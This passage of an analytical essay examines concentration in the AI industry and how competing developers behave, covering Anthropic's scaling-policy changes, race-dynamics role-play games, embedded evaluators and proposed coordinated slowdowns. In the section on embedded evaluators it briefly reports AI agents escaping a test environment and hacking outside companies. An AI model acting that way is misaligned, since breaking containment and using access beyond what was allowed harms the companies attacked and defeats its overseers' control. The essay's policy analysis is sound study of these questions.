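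Spending is a major barrier to entry. According to Chatham House, large American technology companies invested over $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure in 2025. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026) reports 2026 spending plans totalling up to $740 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone. A newcomer could train one good model for less, since much of the equipment serves customers, but it would probably have to rent computing power from companies that sell competing models.

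Chip rules are another barrier. Since 19 November the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026). Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) say the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses such access entirely. If that happens, the rules will extend the American lead and weaken the main source of open-weight models for everyone else.

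Open-weight models make a field more diverse in a way that no contract with a closed developer can. Once people have downloaded a model, its maker cannot withdraw it, raise its price or change its behaviour without telling them. If the maker goes bankrupt or adopts new values, they still have the old version. Other developers can also retrain it for purposes the maker never considered.

But a hundred products built on one open-weight model still belong to one lineage, and increasing returns favour the most popular models here too. Chinese open-weight developers increase the number of separate owners and offer some independence from American companies, but they add little technical variety because they use the same broad approach as the American leaders. They could also stop releasing the weights of new models.

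*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) argues that the market's structure is still unsettled and depends on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build one. Combining these two factors gives four scenarios.

| | Building a competitive model is cheap | Building a competitive model is expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Models are interchangeable** | Generic AI: many suppliers, as with medicines after a patent expires | Brent Crude AI: a few huge suppliers sell much the same product |
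| **Models are not interchangeable** | Specialized Frontiers: different companies lead in different fields | Big AI: a few giants keep pulling ahead |

Big AI is the scenario most likely to turn a lead into lasting power. Gahntz notes that it is also the only one that justifies the leading labs' enormous valuations, so investors are betting on the outcome that should most worry people concerned about concentration. Generic AI would spread ownership widely, but its models could all share a flaw. Specialized Frontiers offers more variety, though mainly in specialist fields, because Gahntz expects general-purpose models to become largely interchangeable in that scenario too.

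Suppliers of chips and computing power do well in all four scenarios, so counting AI developers leaves out what may be the most entrenched part of the industry. If twenty labs depend on one chip supplier, that supplier, or a government with authority over it, can decide which labs keep operating.

Gahntz recommends rules that make systems work together and make it cheaper to change cloud provider. If such rules halved the advantage each extra buyer brings in Arthur's model, B-fans would keep choosing B until A led by more than 40 buyers, and lock-in would take 1,681 buyers on average instead of 441. A better technology would have more time to appear, but one technology would still win eventually unless the advantage stopped growing.

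A financial crash could strengthen the dominant AI firms or help open-source models spread. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a bust like those in railroad history, unless regulators act first. Chatham House suggests that a correction could shift attention from expensive frontier models to cheaper open-source ones. Both could happen at once. Google can pay for AI from its other businesses, while a lab that depends on investors may have to sell itself if they lose confidence. That could leave fewer frontier developers, even as users might turn to cheaper open-weight models.

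The Decentralization Research Center mapped other alternatives in *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), based on 36 interviews and nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. It found that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated but that working alternatives exist everywhere else, and it argues that these don't need to match the frontier. That is reasonable for a hospital or a town council that wants a useful system under its own control. It is less reassuring if the danger is a company whose best model gives it decisive military or economic power. The report also doesn't establish that many people use the alternatives or that they would survive a determined competitor.

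### Whether one company's lead could become permanent

Commercial history gives little reason to expect one company to keep a permanent lead. W. Brian Arthur of the Santa Fe Institute cites Facebook's victory over Myspace, and Google's over Yahoo and AltaVista, as cases where a company that got ahead went on to dominate. But Myspace and AltaVista had both been popular before the eventual winners overtook them, so being early was not enough to win, even in markets with strong increasing returns.

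A lead in AI is likely to last if it helps its owner to extend it. Suppose a company is six months ahead. If its lead lets it progress 10 per cent faster than its rivals, it will be a year ahead after five years. If rivals can copy its discoveries and progress 10 per cent faster than it does, they will catch up in the same time. In late 2026, revenue and computing power favour the leaders, while published research, distillation and staff who change jobs help the followers. Three closed developers are near the front and others are some months behind, so the followers have kept up fairly well so far.

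The self-improving AI that MacAskill expects could change this, because its benefits might not level off the way a popular keyboard's do. A leader with much better automated researchers might progress twice as fast as its rivals instead of 10 per cent faster, and rivals would find it harder to copy the leader if it stopped releasing its best models. Control of chips could have a similar effect. A permanent lead is possible, but it would require self-improvement much stronger than anything seen in past markets, or the power to deny rivals what they need. More developers at the frontier make a permanent lead less likely only if they can get chips independently and stay close enough to catch up.

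### Whether every company could be stuck on one approach

A whole industry can more easily become stuck on one approach, even when its companies compete. The standard railway gauge, for example, comes from a horse-drawn coal line that served a few English mines over two hundred years ago. Over half the world's railways still use it. Many engineers would now prefer a wider gauge but no longer think conversion is worth the cost.

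Deep learning has benefited from similar feedback. Klinger and colleagues cite Hooker's idea of a "hardware lottery", in which a research idea succeeds because it happens to suit the available machines. Graphics chips designed for video games suited deep learning, and its success then attracted money for more data and more chips. A company that abandons deep learning gives up these advantages. It also bears the whole loss if its experiment fails, but shares the benefits with rivals if the experiment succeeds.

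Ignorance about the alternatives further entrenches a technology. Liebowitz and Margolis describe a model by Cowan in which every trial of a technology both improves it and reveals how good it is. A neglected approach gets neither benefit, so it may look poor only because nobody has developed it. This also makes it hard to prove that lock-in has caused harm. Nobody can point to a rival approach that would clearly have been safer than deep learning at the same level of capability, and there may not be one.

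A lot can also change within one approach. Deep learning includes methods as different as diffusion models and language models, and companies can reduce its weaknesses without replacing it. Lock-in to deep learning is harmful only if the approach has a serious flaw that such changes cannot fix, for example if nobody could ever reliably check the goals of a large neural network. The evidence of strong concentration on deep learning makes this kind of capability lock-in a realistic danger, but it doesn't show that the lock-in has already happened.

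Deep learning was once the neglected alternative. Researchers developed many of its key ideas between the 1950s and the 1980s, but the hardware and data to use them at scale arrived only in the 2010s. Arthur warns that a small subsidy will not restore a technology that the market has excluded, while a large one may drive out the current winner. But a modest grant can keep a few people working on an unfashionable idea until conditions change. A university department that supports such work for years may do more to preserve these ideas than another company building the same kind of model as its competitors.

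## How competing developers have behaved

The race models predict that rivals will neglect safety to stay ahead, and the leading AI companies have now competed long enough to compare that prediction with their behavior. The comparison is limited because we can't observe how a single developer would have built the same technology, and a monopolist might have behaved just as badly. The best available method is to look in each case for a reason that only a company with rivals would have. Companies' own explanations should be treated with some suspicion, since blaming competitors is a convenient excuse.

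### A promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stricter safeguards if a model became capable of, for example, helping someone make biological weapons. The company also committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026.

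Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the danger levels had proved ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing doesn't prove that the risk is high. Slower laboratory studies finish only after more powerful models are out. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research institute RAND found that protection against the most capable state hackers is not currently possible and will probably require help from national security agencies.

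Anthropic also argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

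A lone developer would also have faced ambiguous tests and state hackers, but it could have paused without losing its lead to a less careful company. Competition was therefore probably one cause of the decision, though not the only one. Anthropic changed the policy before its models reached the higher levels, so it did not ignore a pause that its own rules required. A lone developer might never have made the promise, because Anthropic made it partly to encourage other companies to make similar ones.

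Anthropic has replaced its old commitments with safety goals that it describes as nonbinding and with reports on its models' risks every three to six months. It revised the policy three more times by the end of May. Some of those revisions may have been minor, but outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company can rewrite so easily.

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The organisers also cited the February decision. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and the Center's newsletter *AISN #86* (November 2026) reported over 1,000 signatures within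 a week. The signatures show distrust of Anthropic, but not what it would have done without rivals.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a company has more influence on others' safety practices when it leads, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). OpenAI also says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding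 two months could not have influenced its model.

Mathematicians fought over credit long before AI companies existed, as Newton and Leibniz did over calculus, so this dispute is weak evidence that competition makes AI companies behave badly. It is better evidence of how independent the companies are. If Buckmaster is right, hearing about a rival's work was enough to make a second company pursue the same line of research.

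Rivalry may also have sped up the mathematics. OpenAI's solution requires an outside force on the fluid, and on 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that works without one. But a company that expects rivals to pick up its ideas has a reason to hide them. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such secrecy makes it harder for rivals to keep restraining themselves.

### Forty-three role-playing games

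Some researchers have studied how people behave when they play rival AI developers in a game. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. A session usually had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn represented two years. Every turn, each team chose two policy actions and decided which research to fund, and it could keep some of these choices secret. When a team deployed the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll helped decide whether the system was safe.

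When research was public, the company teams almost always raced. They spent a good deal of time telling governments that safety mattered, but often neglected it themselves. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay over safety concerns. No team accepted, though many players worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance.

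Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same turn. Each team then rolled separately to determine whether its system was safe, and the game ended badly if any system was unsafe, so each additional system increased the risk.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. Gruetzemacher and colleagues frequently saw strong safety work make no difference because a state started a conflict to prevent an adversary from locking in its values. Teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and at least one powerful team usually broke the agreement in secret.

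In other games, pausing development before the most advanced stage often prevented a catastrophe. The facilitators also thought coordination worked best when governments took over their companies, especially if the governments had an agreement with each other. But if one country won the race, its AI spread that country's values, whether Chinese or Western. The arrangement that seemed safest against accidents could therefore have locked in one power's values.

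The study has serious limits. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it and helped write the paper. They designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. They filled in the standard record for only 17 of the 43 sessions, and they mostly report that something happened "often" or "usually", without counts. Most players were young, educated and from Europe or North America, including those who played Chinese officials, and none of them had anything real to lose.

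The standard game always has two companies, so the results can't show whether a single company would have been more careful. Unlike the real industry, the game is easy to rerun. Researchers could play half the sessions with one company and count how often it accepts the offer to wait.

### Good practices that rivals copy

Competition can also spread good behaviour, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice once a few recruits have done this. This couldn't happen under a monopoly, because recruits would have no other company to tell. But this is a chief executive's account of his own company's influence, and nobody has tested it.

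Anthropic cites its scaling policy as an example of one developer influencing others, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Imitation may not be the only reason, since the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. California, New York and the European Union later drew on such frameworks for their own rules. Those rules stayed in place when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, though they mainly require companies to publish their plans for managing risk rather than to pause.

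A more recent example is the embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in September 2026 and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In October the company gave this access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says that the company cannot veto the evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

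OpenAI acted about a month after Anthropic, which fits the theory that rivals copy good practice. But OpenAI had other reasons to invite scrutiny. In July it had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Amodei, a White House accord had also recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Competition may have helped, but a monopolist whose agents had done the same might also have invited evaluators.

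The two arrangements also differ. OpenAI's assessors work within an agreed scope, and the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A practice can weaken as it spreads if each company adopts the version that suits it.

Embedded evaluators could help rivals trust one another. A company that holds back needs to know whether its competitor is doing the same, but neither wants to reveal its research. An evaluator with access to both could confirm that they were keeping an agreement without revealing either company's secrets to the other. But if both companies rely on METR, it may overlook the same kind of danger at both.

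### Keeping a discovery quiet

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first. Both also brought forward their own move to newer standards that the weaknesses don't affect.

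Three months after OpenAI's dispute over credit with a collaborator of an Anthropic mathematician, OpenAI and Anthropic both withheld details that would have brought either of them great prestige. They probably did so because publishing a method for breaking cryptography would endanger their own systems and customers, whereas publishing a proof about fluids endangers nobody. Withholding the details was therefore a much smaller sacrifice than pausing development would be, and it is weak evidence that the companies would show restraint if it meant losing their lead.

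A monopolist could have kept the secret at least as easily. But having two developers did provide a warning, because when both make such discoveries within a short time, others may soon make them too. If twenty companies had models this capable, the secret would probably not last long.

### Attempts to slow down together

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. The signers wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by refusing to cooperate, although both would be better off if both cooperated. OpenAI's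 chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company had helped shape the letter's wording.

Amodei took up the call on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models are strong enough for this, and he thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He notes that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support.

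Altman agreed publicly that day. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied "Dario is right" (Brewster 2026, *'Dario is right'*), and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026) reports that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. One would expect this agreement if competition were keeping the labs from being as cautious as they all wanted to be. But one would also expect it if they wanted to look responsible, since endorsing a slowdown doesn't restrict a company until a rule takes effect.

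In November Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block risky training. It would also limit how quickly AI can be used to improve AI, by making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

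Anthropic has already adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The 14 days are about a sixth to a quarter of the wait Amodei would accept if the law applied to every developer. The difference roughly indicates how much caution Anthropic thinks it would give up because of competition, although Amodei may also want a longer wait for companies he trusts less than his own.

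These measures also show that a company under competitive pressure can slow down a little by itself. OpenAI also slowed down when it paused its model training after the Hugging Face breach. Neither company has stopped long enough to test whether it would fall behind its competitors.

### Whom a slowdown would shut out

Critics told NPR that a slowdown among the largest companies could consolidate their power just as many others are trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), a term for rules that come to serve the companies they are supposed to control.

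Not all the critics want AI companies left alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race among a handful of companies is dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that when Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to go public. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The promise to preserve their advantage makes it easier for the leading companies to agree, but it worries the companies behind them.

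Developers can coordinate more easily when there are few of them. If each company independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping an agreement, there is an 81 per cent chance that all of them keep it in a group of four, but only a 36 per cent chance in a group of twenty. However, a small group can also more easily agree on rules that keep newcomers out. For this reason, competition law usually forbids rivals from jointly limiting what they produce. Corrigan expected the AI industry to become less competitive because its supply chain and its emphasis on ever larger models favour established companies.

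How much a slowdown entrenches the leaders depends on which companies it applies to. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and the law imposes a three-month wait with each new generation of models. If the wait applies only to the most advanced models in the world, a follower gains three months each time and catches up after two generations. If it applies to every company that greatly improves on its own last model, the six-month gap remains. Fixed costs would hurt followers more, since testing that costs $50 million a year is 0.5 per cent of a $10 billion budget but half of a $100 million one.

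Some of the exclusion would be deliberate. Amodei wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls, which would help keep Chinese developers behind. A rule that bound only the leaders would be fairer to smaller companies and keep the field more open. But it would also bring followers closer to the leaders, and in the Armstrong model, a leader with a smaller lead can take fewer safety precautions without being overtaken.
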